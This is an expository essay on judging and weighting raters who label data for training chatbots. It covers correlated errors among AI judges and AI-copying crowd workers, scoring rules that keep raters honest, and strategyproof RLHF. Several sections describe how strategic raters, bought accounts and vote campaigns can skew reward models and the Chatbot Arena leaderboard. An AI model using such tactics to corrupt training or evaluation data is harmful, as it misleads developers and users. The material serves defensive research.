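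A shopper soon learns whether a television has the right resolution, but medical outcomes are much noisier. Suppose 2% of patients who follow the friendly ibuprofen response develop a kidney problem, compared with 1% of those who follow the cautious one. To tell which response is safer with a 5% chance of error each way, the developer would need about 3,200 patients in each group and would have to ensure the groups were otherwise similar.

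The developer must also decide how long to wait. In the currency study, 6.6% of trades were toxic within one second and 69% within a minute, since random price movements eventually make most trades briefly profitable. One client had the highest share of toxic trades after one second and the lowest after 70 seconds. A rater's score could depend just as much on the waiting period, for example if a response makes users happy for a day but causes problems a month later. Raters on a six-week contract may have left by then, but the developer can still correct the labels they gave.

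## When raters agree for the wrong reasons

Expert reviews are expensive and outcomes arrive late, so developers will keep judging raters mostly by how often they agree with one another. Agreement is evidence of knowledge only if the raters reached their answers separately, because raters who copy the same source always agree, even when the source is wrong.

### Three copiers and two experts

Suppose five raters label whether chatbot responses contain a medical error, and half of the responses do. Three of them paste every response into the same AI system and submit its answer, which is right 70% of the time. The other two are experts who work independently and are each right 85% of the time. A copier and an expert agree on 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 64% of items.

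| Pair | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two copiers | 100% |
| A copier and an expert | 64% |
| Two experts | 74.5% |

The copiers are always the majority, so a one-coin model that starts from the majority vote treats the AI's answer as correct on every item. It estimates the copiers' accuracy at 100% and each expert's at 64%, and further rounds change nothing. Even if the developer caps accuracy at 99%, the three copiers have a combined weight of 13.8, compared with 1.15 for the two experts. The final answers are right 70% of the time, less often than either expert alone.

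Triangular estimation makes the same mistake, because the pair it compares each rater with always consists of two copiers.

If the developer knew about the copying, they could count the three copiers as one rater. The best rule would then be to follow the experts when they agree and the AI when they don't, which is right 90.1% of the time.

Misjudging the raters does more damage in this example than counting the AI three times. With the true accuracies, each copier would have a weight of 0.85 and each expert 1.73, so two experts who agree would still outvote three copiers. The answers would be as good as with the best rule, but the developer would be 93% confident in the AI's answer when the experts split, instead of 70%. With five copiers, the copiers would always outvote the experts, even with the true accuracies.

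The labels do contain signs that the raters' errors are not independent. If the experts were 64% accurate and made independent errors, they would agree with each other on 54% of items, but they agree on 74.5%. The three-rater calculation also gives inconsistent results. It correctly returns accuracies of 70%, 85% and 85% for one copier and the two experts, but returns 100%, 100% and 64% for two copiers and one expert. If errors were independent, an expert's estimated accuracy would be about the same in every trio.

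But the developer can't tell from the labels alone which raters share the errors. The same data could come from three perfect raters and two experts who learned from the same faulty textbook. To find out, the developer can get trusted answers for a few of the items on which both experts disagree with the copiers. These are 23% of all items, and in this example the experts are right on 93% of them.

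### When AI judges share errors

Balasubramanian and colleagues study this problem with AI systems as the raters, or judges. They use the Ising model, which comes from physics. If J is 1 for a "yes" vote and 0 for a "no" vote, then for each true answer

P(votes) ∝ exp(Σ hj Jj + Σ Wjk Jj Jk)

The first sum runs over judges and the second over pairs. h is a judge's own tendency to say "yes", and W measures how strongly two judges tend to say "yes" together. If every W is zero, the judges are independent. If W is the same whatever the true answer, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with different weights. If W depends on the true answer, particular combinations of votes carry information too.

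In one three-judge example, judges 1 and 3 share training data and prompts, so they usually vote together, while judge 2 tends to vote differently.

| Judge | Says "yes" when the answer is yes | Says "yes" when the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 92% |
| 2 | 38% | 3% |
| 3 | 25% | 98% |

Suppose judge 1 says "no" and the other two say "yes". Judge 1 is usually wrong, so this "no" is evidence for yes, as is judge 2's rare "yes". A method that assumes independence gives yes a probability of 96.8%. But judges 1 and 3 seldom split this way, and when they do, the true answer is usually no. This combination of three votes is 25 times as likely when the answer is no, so the correct probability of yes is 3.8%.

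The example is extreme because two of the judges usually vote against the truth and this combination of votes appears on only about one item in 400. Over all eight possible combinations, the paper's probabilities imply that assuming independence raises the error rate from 13.8% to 16.2%.

Adding judges doesn't necessarily help, even if each one is better than chance. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this for a case like the following. When a response has no error, 35% of judges wrongly flag one. When a response has an error, the judges tend to be right or wrong together. In seven cases out of ten, 90% of them flag the error, and in the other three only 10% do. A vote that assumes the judges are independent misses those three in ten, even with a million judges.

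A method that models the dependence can catch them, because a 10% flag rate is too low even for a response without an error. This works only because the shared mistakes here leave a recognizable pattern. Copiers who always agree leave none, and adding more of them never makes the developer's results more accurate than the AI's.

The paper also tested six AI judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models, on three tasks. They judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a news summary was accurate. The methods had no access to trusted answers during fitting.

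| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising model, same W for both answers | Ising model, W depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Modeling dependence beat the weighted vote by 7 or 8 points on every task. But for toxicity, the "trusted" answer was whether at least half of a group of human raters had called the comment toxic, so the gain there means only that the method matched a human majority more often.

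### From AI judges to people

The mathematics also applies to human raters, who can share errors because they had the same training, read the same ambiguous instructions or used the same chatbot. But fitting the model to human raters is much harder. Six judges form 15 pairs and can all label every item, while the 6,400 raters behind HelpSteer3 form about 20 million pairs, with very little overlap in the items they labeled.

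A developer could instead model dependence between groups. Balasubramanian and colleagues mention earlier methods that cluster raters by source or organization. They consider these methods appropriate for some crowds but a poor fit for AI judges, whose similarities cut across such groups. With HelpSteer3, NVIDIA could have estimated one shared tendency for each vendor's raters. Another option is to give each item a hidden factor that affects all the raters, such as how misleading the item is. This needs far fewer parameters than a separate W for every pair.

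### How many raters use AI

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using AI. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, which suggests that some of the others had missed it. But researchers worried about the problem were probably more likely to respond. The survey counts researchers who noticed any AI use, so it doesn't show what share of answers came from AI. It cites earlier estimates that 30–40% of crowd workers use AI for writing tasks.

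The most common warning signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44 researchers. Fourteen had noticed very similar answers from different workers. A preference comparison has no writing style, so a developer could check only speed and similarity, unless raters also had to write a reason for their choice.

Commercial raters use AI too. Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. One said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught using AI. Another admitted using it for "a little boost" and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms used AI to complete a task.

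According to an internal document, AI detectors are unreliable, so the people who review raters' work should not use them. Reviewers should instead judge the overall pattern, and not tell raters why they suspect them. Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies and sometimes chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

Raters can share an AI's errors without breaking any rules. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 raters identified themes in excerpts from community conversations, such as mistrust of vaccines. Some raters worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by an AI model and could accept or ignore them. Five raters labeled each excerpt. The main results, for GPT-4's suggestions on 200 excerpts, were:

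| Measure | Unaided raters | Raters who saw suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels also chosen by at least three of five raters | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels also chosen by all five raters | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score (F1) when the raters' majority counts as the truth | 0.47 | 0.79 |

An agreement model would count the second column as evidence of better raters. It would also score GPT-4 much higher, though GPT-4's labels hadn't changed. Raters who saw suggestions took longer per excerpt, partly because they had an extra question to answer, so they weren't just rushing. They also failed basic comprehension questions about as often as unaided raters did, so such questions wouldn't have revealed the AI's influence.

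The suggestions could have been correct, in which case following them would have improved the labels. Schroeder and colleagues can't rule this out, because the themes were open to interpretation and they made the comparison with other crowd workers. The experiment also used older models, and experts might be harder to sway.

### Bought and shared accounts

One person with several accounts can produce matching labels without any AI. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for Outlier, CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific, which are platforms for data work or research studies. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real or fake AI-training accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider alerted it. The leading training companies ban account reselling and say they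 have safeguards against it.

Selling accounts also makes their histories misleading. If a physician builds an excellent record and sells the account to a generalist, the developer will keep weighting the generalist's labels as if they came from the physician.

Careless and AI-written work can be widespread even at a major vendor. Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. According to a summary of the Inc. report, AllMind's *Scale AI’s Spam, Security Woes Plagued the Company While Serving Google*, unqualified contractors had submitted large amounts of gibberish and AI-generated text. Gibberish rarely matches between raters, so an agreement model should give low scores to contractors who submit it. AI-generated answers to the same question often match, so contractors who submit them could get high scores.

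### The surprisingly popular answer

Raters can also share a mistake because most of them lack the same fact, as the generalists do with ibuprofen and lisinopril. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find the minority who know it. Each person answers the question and predicts how other people will answer. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

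In their main example, people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most say yes because it is a large, famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People know these two figures but aren't certain which case is real, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. The actual share is 60%, lower than predicted, so "no" is surprisingly popular, and it is correct.

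The method works because people who know an uncommon fact often know that it is uncommon. In the experiments, those who said no expected to be in the minority, while those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them. Weighting votes by confidence didn't help, because both groups were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues prove that two questions can have identical votes and confidence but opposite correct answers, so no method based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer.

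Across 490 items from seven studies with 20 to 51 people each, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general-knowledge questions, where people mostly predicted that votes would split almost evenly, which left little room for surprise.

The surprisingly popular method also helped art professionals judge which works were worth more than $30,000. Expensive works are rare, so the professionals tended to guess low. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of answering correctly, and the panel's majority vote had only a 10% chance. The method corrected this bias by requiring only about 25% of the votes, instead of 50%, for a high valuation.

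Results for predictions of future events are weaker. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three preregistered studies:

| Events and forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| Football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football games, top scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
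| US elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| US elections, top scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| US elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Basketball games, knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

Among tested experts, the method produced two or three extra correct forecasts in football and three or four in the elections, gains small enough to be chance. Among self-described experts, it did worse than a majority vote. A developer using the method would therefore do better to test raters' knowledge than to ask them how much they know.

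The method treats each item separately, so it needs no history of a rater's work and suits raters who give only a few labels. But it needs more labels per item than most preference data has. Suppose raters correctly predict that 10% of people will choose a response. In a panel of five, a single vote is 20%, which is enough to make that response surprisingly popular, whether the vote came from a physician or a misclick. If each rater misclicks 10% of the time, at least one of the five will misclick on 41% of items.

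The method doesn't solve the copying problem either, because its proof also assumes conditional independence. Suppose 60% of a large pool copy an AI that is right 70% of the time, and the rest are independent experts who are right 85% of the time. Everyone knows the pool averages 76% accuracy, but nobody realizes that the copiers share errors. When the AI is wrong, the right answer gets 34% of the votes. If each rater reasons correctly from their own label, the average prediction for the right answer is 49%, so the method picks the AI's answer.

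Raters might also lie. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out that the original method assumes participants aren't strategic. The campaigner against painkillers, for example, could predict very few votes for the cautious response to make its actual support look surprisingly high.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the idea to ranking several options. Four chatbot responses can be ranked in 24 different orders, and few raters could predict how often people would choose each one, so the extension uses partial rankings and partial predictions.

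### Checking for copied labels

Gold questions can show whether two raters make the same mistakes. If two raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on 9% of questions, or four or five out of 50. If they both copy the same AI, and it is right 70% of the time, they will both be wrong on 30%, or 15 out of 50.

However, honest raters share mistakes too, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose everyone gets half the questions right, and each rater has a 40% chance of getting each of the others right. Each rater is then right 70% of the time overall. If their mistakes were independent, two honest raters would both be wrong on 9% of questions, but here they are both wrong on 18%. The developer should compare a suspicious pair with other pairs who answered the same questions, not with the 9% figure.

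Easy gold questions are almost useless for this test because both the AI and a careful rater get them right. The developer needs questions that common AI systems get wrong but careful people can answer.

Ordinary items can reveal clusters of near-identical raters if the raters share enough of them. Two honest raters who are each 95% accurate, with independent errors, agree on 90.5% of yes/no items, so they have about a 2% chance of matching on all 40 items in a set. But 100 such raters form 4,950 pairs, so about 90 pairs would match by chance. With 100 shared items, the expected number of chance matches falls below one, but the developer would have to send everyone the same batch to get that much overlap.

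Raters may form a cluster because they copy each other, because one person runs several accounts, or because they deliberately choose whatever they expect the majority to choose. They may also be real experts. The developer can limit the damage to the combined answer without knowing the cause, by counting the cluster as one rater until trusted answers show whether its members deserve more weight.

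The developer can also run several common AI models on the same items and compare their answers with each rater's. High overall agreement is weak evidence of copying, because a good rater and a good model are both often right. The informative items are those the model gets wrong. In the example with three copiers, an independent expert repeats the AI's mistake on 15% of those items, while a copier repeats it on all of them, so an expert would repeat three mistakes in a row only about 0.3% of the time. This test can also mislead on questions like the one about ibuprofen, where an honest generalist and a chatbot may share a common misconception.

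Raters may use a model that the developer didn't test, but models resemble one another. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's (F1 of 0.62) better than they matched the unaided raters' majority (0.44). Comparing raters with one model may therefore reveal some copying from another.

Even a fairly accurate check will flag some honest raters. If 20% of raters copy, and a check catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of honest raters, one in five of the flagged raters will be honest. That error rate may be acceptable for choosing whose labels to review, but not for dismissing people.

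## How raters respond to being down-weighted

Raters who learn that a developer is scoring them can change how they label, and the change depends on what they want. Some want more weight because a good score may bring better-paid projects or keep them on the platform. Others want the trained model to behave in a particular way, such as a campaigner who wants chatbots to warn people off painkillers. A rule that rewards accuracy can make honesty the best choice for raters who want weight, but the campaigner may be willing to give up some weight to change the model.

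### Exaggerating to gain weight

Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, study forecasters who want as much weight as possible. In each round, every forecaster reports the probability of an event. After the outcome, an algorithm multiplies each forecaster's weight by

1 - η × error

where η sets how strongly one round affects the weight. One common measure is the absolute error, the distance between the report and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is b and reports p then expects an error of

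b(1-p) + (1-b)p = b + p(1-2b)

If b is below 0.5, this is smallest at p = 0. A forecaster who puts the probability at 49% therefore reports 0, and one who puts it at 51% reports 1. If one forecaster puts it at 49% and another is certain the event will happen, their beliefs average 74.5%, but their reports of 0 and 1 average 50%.

FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined election polls, rated pollsters mainly by absolute error. Roughgarden and Schrijvers don't show that any pollster exaggerated. They cite evidence that weather forecasters misreport, for example by reporting a 5% chance of rain to the public as 25%, but those forecasters were responding to people's dislike of unexpected rain, not to a weighting rule.

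Squared error removes the incentive to exaggerate. The expected error becomes

b(1-p)² + (1-b)p² = b(1-b) + (p-b)²

which is smallest when the report equals the belief. Someone who is 80% sure and says so expects a squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for claiming certainty. Under absolute error, honesty costs 0.32 and claiming certainty costs 0.20.

A proper scoring rule scores probability reports so that forecasters expect their best score when they report their true beliefs. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that a weighting rule of this kind is incentive compatible, meaning that forecasters do best by reporting honestly, if and only if it is a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, honest reporting is also best for groups who collude to raise their total weight, because the group's expected total is the sum of its members' expected weights.

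If the developer's own loss is also the squared error, the standard algorithm works as well with selfish forecasters as with honest ones. The problem is harder if the developer cares about absolute error. The paper compares the algorithm's long-run loss with that of the best single forecaster:

| Forecasters | Weighting rule | Algorithm's loss relative to the best forecaster's |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Standard, absolute error | At most 2 times |
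| Selfish | Standard, absolute error | At least 4 times in the worst case |
| Selfish | Spherical, a proper scoring rule | At most 3.41 times |
| Selfish | Brier, a proper scoring rule, with some randomness in the final answer | At most 2.62 times |

When forecasters are honest, a randomized algorithm can eventually do about as well as the best forecaster. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that no natural algorithm can guarantee this for absolute error when forecasters are selfish. These results describe worst cases, but the truthful rules also did substantially better than the standard rule in their simulations.

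A rater who only picks one of two responses can't exaggerate their confidence. If the developer scores the choice against the truth, a rater who wants a high weight does best by picking the response they think is more likely to be right. Raters can exaggerate if they also report confidence or use a scale like HelpSteer3's, where someone with a slight preference could claim a response is much better.

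### Competing for a larger share

A rater's influence depends on their share of the total weight, so doubling everyone's weight changes no one's influence. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, show that when forecasters care about their share, scoring them by squared error no longer makes honest reporting their best strategy.

Suppose ten forecasters have equal weights and η is 0.5. Nine of them report 0, and the tenth believes the event has a 50% chance. If it happens, the other nine lose half their weight, so each unit of weight the tenth forecaster keeps is a larger share of the total. If it doesn't happen, the others lose nothing. The tenth forecaster therefore gains more from scoring well if the event happens, and maximizes their expected share by reporting about 62%. With η at 0.1, the best report is about 52%, so a smaller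 η reduces the distortion.

Freeman and colleagues fix this by updating the shares directly:

new share = old share × (1 - η × (own error - average error))

The average error weights each forecaster by their share. Forecasters with below-average errors gain exactly what the others lose, so the shares still add up to 1. A forecaster's new share is a linear function of their own error, so minimizing their expected error also maximizes their expected share. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) gives the same reason for using linear updates.

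In the long run, the rule also predicts almost as well as the best single forecaster. Its regret, which is its total loss minus that forecaster's, is at most 2√(T ln K) with K forecasters and T rounds. For 100 forecasters and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 429, or about 0.04 per round. On forecasts of American football games from a FiveThirtyEight contest, the rule performed almost identically to its untruthful counterpart. Both algorithms received the same reports, so the test shows that making the algorithm truthful reduced accuracy only slightly, but not whether people would have reported more honestly.

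A forecaster who plans several rounds ahead can still gain by lying, although the gains in Freeman and colleagues' examples are negligible. According to *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023), later work showed that a standard algorithm keeps such forecasters' reports within about 1/√T of their beliefs. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) shows that exact honesty is compatible with vanishing average regret.

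### A truthful rule for human feedback

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply squared error to raters. Each rater reports the probability that one response is better than another, and the developer trains on the weighted average. After each round of comparisons, the developer finds out which responses really were better and updates every rater's weight:

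new weight = old weight × (1 - α × average squared error)

Hao and Duan prove that raters who want to maximize their total weight over time do best by reporting honestly. With N raters and T rounds, they set α to (2/3)√(2 ln N / T), which keeps regret below 3√(T ln N / 2). For 50 raters, this bound is 0.19 per round after 500 rounds and 0.06 after 5,000. Under a simple average, regret can grow in proportion to T, so regret per round may never fall to zero.

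The guarantee doesn't cover raters who care about their share, which the developer uses to combine the reports. Hao and Duan's rule is the same squared-error rule that Freeman and colleagues' tenth forecaster could exploit.

A follow-up, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), shows how an arbitrary cutoff can encourage lying. Suppose a rater gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater who is 60% sure expects a weight of 0.3 for honestly reporting 60% and 0.6 for reporting 80% or more. Developers who sort raters into tiers by accuracy could create the same problem.

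Hao and Duan's rule requires a realized outcome, which most preference comparisons don't have. The 2024 paper assumes that the developer releases the model and learns from customers which response was better. The follow-up uses tasks with physical answers, such as whether a road is congested or a radio channel is busy, which sensors and transmission records can later provide. Hao and Duan acknowledge that generic crowdsourcing tasks have no such check.

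The check doesn't have to be perfect. If it is wrong at random 10% of the time, someone who is 90% sure does best by reporting 82%, which is a small distortion. But Hao and Duan assume that the check's errors are unrelated to the raters' reports, which would be false if customers shared the generalists' belief about ibuprofen.

The experiments don't test how people respond to the rule. In the 2024 paper, the computer generated the raters' preferences and the outcomes at random. In one of the follow-up's simulations, the best of five raters ended up with over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. That rater was easy to find because its reports were within 0.1 of the truth, while everyone else's were off by at least 0.45.

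### When peers replace the outcome

Without an outcome to check ratings against, the developer may score raters by how often they agree with their peers. A rater who wants more weight then has to predict what those peers will say.

Suppose a rater is 80% sure that a response contains a subtle medical error. Call this answer A, and call "no error" answer B. The rater knows that peers flag 35% of such errors and wrongly flag 10% of sound responses. The chance that a peer says A is

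0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.30

The rater therefore expects 70% of peers to say B, so saying B gives a 70% chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen peer, compared with 30% for A. A rater who wants weight should say B despite being 80% sure it is wrong. Using squared error to score a probability report wouldn't help, because the rater would honestly report a 30% chance that the peer says A.

Hao and Duan prove that the versions of expectation-maximization weighting commonly used for crowdsourcing aren't truthful, because raters can look more reliable by siding with the majority instead of reporting what they believe. In the extreme case, everyone says "no error" about every response and, like the three copiers, looks perfectly accurate.

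Agreement scoring rewards honesty in some cases. If half of all responses contain an error and everyone detects errors with 80% accuracy, a rater who sees one expects a peer to see it too with probability 68%, so reporting it is more likely to produce agreement than hiding it. But agreement scoring can penalize honesty when raters know something they expect their peers to miss. A physician who has worked with generalists for a week may learn that warning about ibuprofen lowers the physician's score.

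This kind of conformity is hard to spot in the data because it raises agreement. The reward model would also wrongly learn from the physician's labels that the friendly response is better. Some payment schemes are meant to reward informed dissent without an answer key, but a weight based on simple agreement lowers the influence of raters who offer it.

### Building a reputation and spending it

A rater can also label honestly for a long time so that later lies carry more weight. Suppose the campaigner labels routine items so carefully that the developer estimates the campaigner's reliability at 0.95. With log-odds weights, each of the campaigner's labels then has a weight of 2.94. If the campaigner rejects a sound answer about painkillers, that rejection outweighs approvals from two raters with a reliability of 0.8, whose combined weight is only 2.77.

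A rater with an agenda may be able to lie without ever losing their reputation for accuracy. If they get every routine item right, they can lie on one item in 20 and keep a measured accuracy of 95%. If the gold questions cover only routine topics, lies on other topics don't lower measured accuracy at all.

This is possible because, with a single reliability score, trust that a rater earns on one subject also counts on others. Scoring raters separately on medication would expose the campaigner, but without trusted answers about medication, it could also penalize the physician.

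Truthful weighting rules don't deter the campaigner either. Under these rules, lying lowers a rater's expected weight, but the campaigner built up weight in order to lie with it and is willing to lose it.

### Raters who want a particular model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who care only about how the trained model behaves. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do.

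In one of the paper's examples, one of two raters values only caution and the other values only warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while Response B scores 0.75 on caution and 0 on warmth. A method that maximizes the raters' total satisfaction should choose A, for a total of 1.0, over B, for a total of 0.75.

The rater who values caution can change the result by pretending to dislike warmth as much as the other rater likes it. The two opinions about warmth cancel out, so the method picks B based on caution alone. The dishonest rater's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0. More labels wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimate of the false preference more precise.

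Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under an existing method called Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single strategic rater can bring average satisfaction close to zero even when a very good model is available. In the proof, this rater disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

Making a method fully strategyproof can also greatly lower raters' average satisfaction. With k raters, such a method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average, or 5% with 20 raters. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. Following one rater can leave all the others with almost no satisfaction, and the two fixed options may both be bad. This is again the worst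 case, and following one rater does little harm when raters broadly agree.

### Taking the median

As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose fitting a separate reward model to each rater's labels, which gives a number for how much the rater values each feature. They then take the median across raters for each feature. If three raters value caution at 1, 2 and 9, the median is 2 and the mean is 4. If the third rater claims 90 instead of 9, the mean rises to 31 but the median stays at 2.

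The method also allows for estimation error by choosing the model that does best under the least favorable plausible medians. It is provably approximately strategyproof, meaning that a rater can gain only a limited amount by lying, and the limit shrinks as each rater provides more labels. With enough raters and enough labels from each, the chosen model approaches the best one available.

The proof rests on three main assumptions:

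- Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features.
- Each rater's comparisons cover the whole range of models that training could produce.
- The developer can adjust each feature independently of the others.

The last assumption is doubtful for chatbots, because a more cautious response also tends to be longer and less direct. The method also needs many labels per rater, because the limit on a rater's gain is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels from that rater. If the features are the 4,096 numbers that one version of Llama computes for each response, a developer would need about 410,000 labels from each rater to bring √(d/n) down to 0.1. The average HelpSteer3 rater gave about two dozen. The approach is more plausible with a handful of broad features, such as caution, warmth and length.

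*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also considers full strategyproofness too restrictive. Its method instead limits how much a group can gain by misreporting.

Another way to reduce manipulation is to stop raters from exaggerating how strongly they feel. Suppose nine raters are indifferent between two styles, and a tenth honestly prefers one of them 60% of the time. The preferred style wins 51% of comparisons, which gives a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.04. If the tenth rater exaggerates by always picking it, the style wins 55% and the gap is 0.20, five times as large.

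*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyzes the limiting case in which raters always choose the response they prefer. Raters can then lie about which response they prefer, but not about how strongly they prefer it. The paper proves that in this limit, ordinary training on human feedback approaches a strategyproof voting rule that decides each issue separately. The drawback is that this rule gives mild and strong preferences equal weight.

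### Votes on a public leaderboard

A few votes might be enough to change a result on a public leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models, anyone can enter a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes, much as a developer fits a reward model. Developers of the ranked models have an interest in the outcome.

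*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used records of about 1.7 million real votes to simulate manipulation of the site's model ranking. With no defenses, most one-place moves near the top took fewer than 1,000 votes, and moves of up to four places rarely took more than 5,000. Pushing the third-ranked model down one place took 3,125 votes because it already had over 77,000. Lower-ranked models usually have fewer votes and were easier to move.

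The researchers told Chatbot Arena about the problem before publishing. The site already had some protection against bots and didn't know of any real attempts to manipulate the ranking. The paper discusses several defenses:

- Requiring users to log in makes each extra account more expensive.
- Limiting votes per account forces a manipulator to use more accounts. With a limit of 20, a thousand votes would take 50.
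- CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots, make each vote more expensive.
- Comparing each user's votes with typical voting patterns can reveal suspicious accounts.

A manipulator can avoid the last check by using the public ranking to imitate ordinary users. The paper therefore suggests publishing slightly altered scores, so that imitators copy the wrong pattern. In its simulations, altering the scores more made manipulators easier to detect but made the published ranking less accurate. None of these defenses would stop someone who could pay many real people to vote.

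A reward model has no public ranking to watch, so a manipulator would find it harder to tell whether their labels were having any effect. But a developer may have far fewer labels on a narrow topic than Chatbot Arena has on a leading model. On a topic with 200 comparisons, 20 false labels make up a tenth of the data.

Modeling raters' biases doesn't fully solve the problem. Community Notes, a program on the social network X, lets users rate notes that add context to posts. Its algorithm predicts each rating as

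overall average + rater's friendliness + note's helpfulness + rater's bias × note's bias

The Community Notes algorithm separates helpfulness from bias, which should prevent a note from succeeding merely because one side likes it. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated raters who fit the algorithm's assumptions, then added a minority who deliberately gave helpful notes low ratings, and found the algorithm vulnerable to them. Its formula accounts for lenient and biased raters but has no term for someone who rates a note down because it is helpful.

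### Leaving, trying less and starting again

Real raters can also quit, put in less effort or open new accounts. None of the studies above tracked raters before and after their weight was cut, so they can't show how common these responses are. There is some evidence that raters respond to screening. Hao and Duan cite research in which a substantial number of Mechanical Turk workers gave false answers about their background, experience or equipment to get better-paid tasks. The trade in accounts for training platforms also suggests that people who lose access can often regain it by buying an account.

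Down-weighting can bias later labels if the raters who quit over it differ from those who stay. In Ghafouri and colleagues' PluriHarms analysis, the less consistent raters were more lenient about harm. If they were down-weighted and quit, later labels would come from a stricter group, and restoring the weights wouldn't bring those raters back.

Users who rate chats for free can leave especially easily. Van Roy and Yan, who study how to protect recommendation systems from manipulation, argue that asking for something like a credit card number would limit fake identities but would intrude on privacy and drive users away from many services. According to the leaderboard study, people may also behave differently once they have to log in. *Users as Annotators* describes contracts, performance tests and gold questions as infeasible for ordinary anonymous users, so a developer has few ways to keep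 good raters or exclude bad ones.

Raters who are wrongly scored as unreliable may put in less effort, which can make the score accurate. For example, a physician who was down-weighted because of correct answers about ibuprofen may decide that careful reading is pointless and start skimming if the pay is the same either way.

Penalized raters have the most reason to open new accounts when newcomers start with more weight than they have. If a developer gives newcomers the weight of a rater with 80% accuracy, 1.39, then a rater whose estimated accuracy has fallen to 60%, with a weight of 0.41, could more than triple that weight by opening a new account.

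Starting newcomers at zero weight removes this incentive but penalizes honest newcomers. If each rater's first ten labels don't count, a rater who gives 25 labels loses 40% of them. A developer who trains in batches can avoid most of this loss by holding back the first labels and counting them after the rater passes a check.

### Secret or public weights

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that raters become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their labels. According to work it cites by Siththaranjan and colleagues, ordinary reward modeling resembles a Borda count when the data come from people with different hidden preferences. In a Borda count, an option's score depends on how often it beats the other options. A rater who understands this can help a favorite response by voting against its closest rival, even when the rival is better than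 the response it is being compared with.

Secrecy makes such calculations harder, but raters can learn a lot from which projects they get and how much they earn. Secrecy also prevents honest raters from correcting a misunderstanding. A physician who doesn't know that the developer has down-weighted the ibuprofen labels won't know to explain them.

Truthful rules, by contrast, work best when raters know how they work. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* assumes that forecasters know how the algorithm assigns weights. Raters who don't know that a rule rewards honest probabilities may exaggerate out of habit or follow bad advice from other raters.

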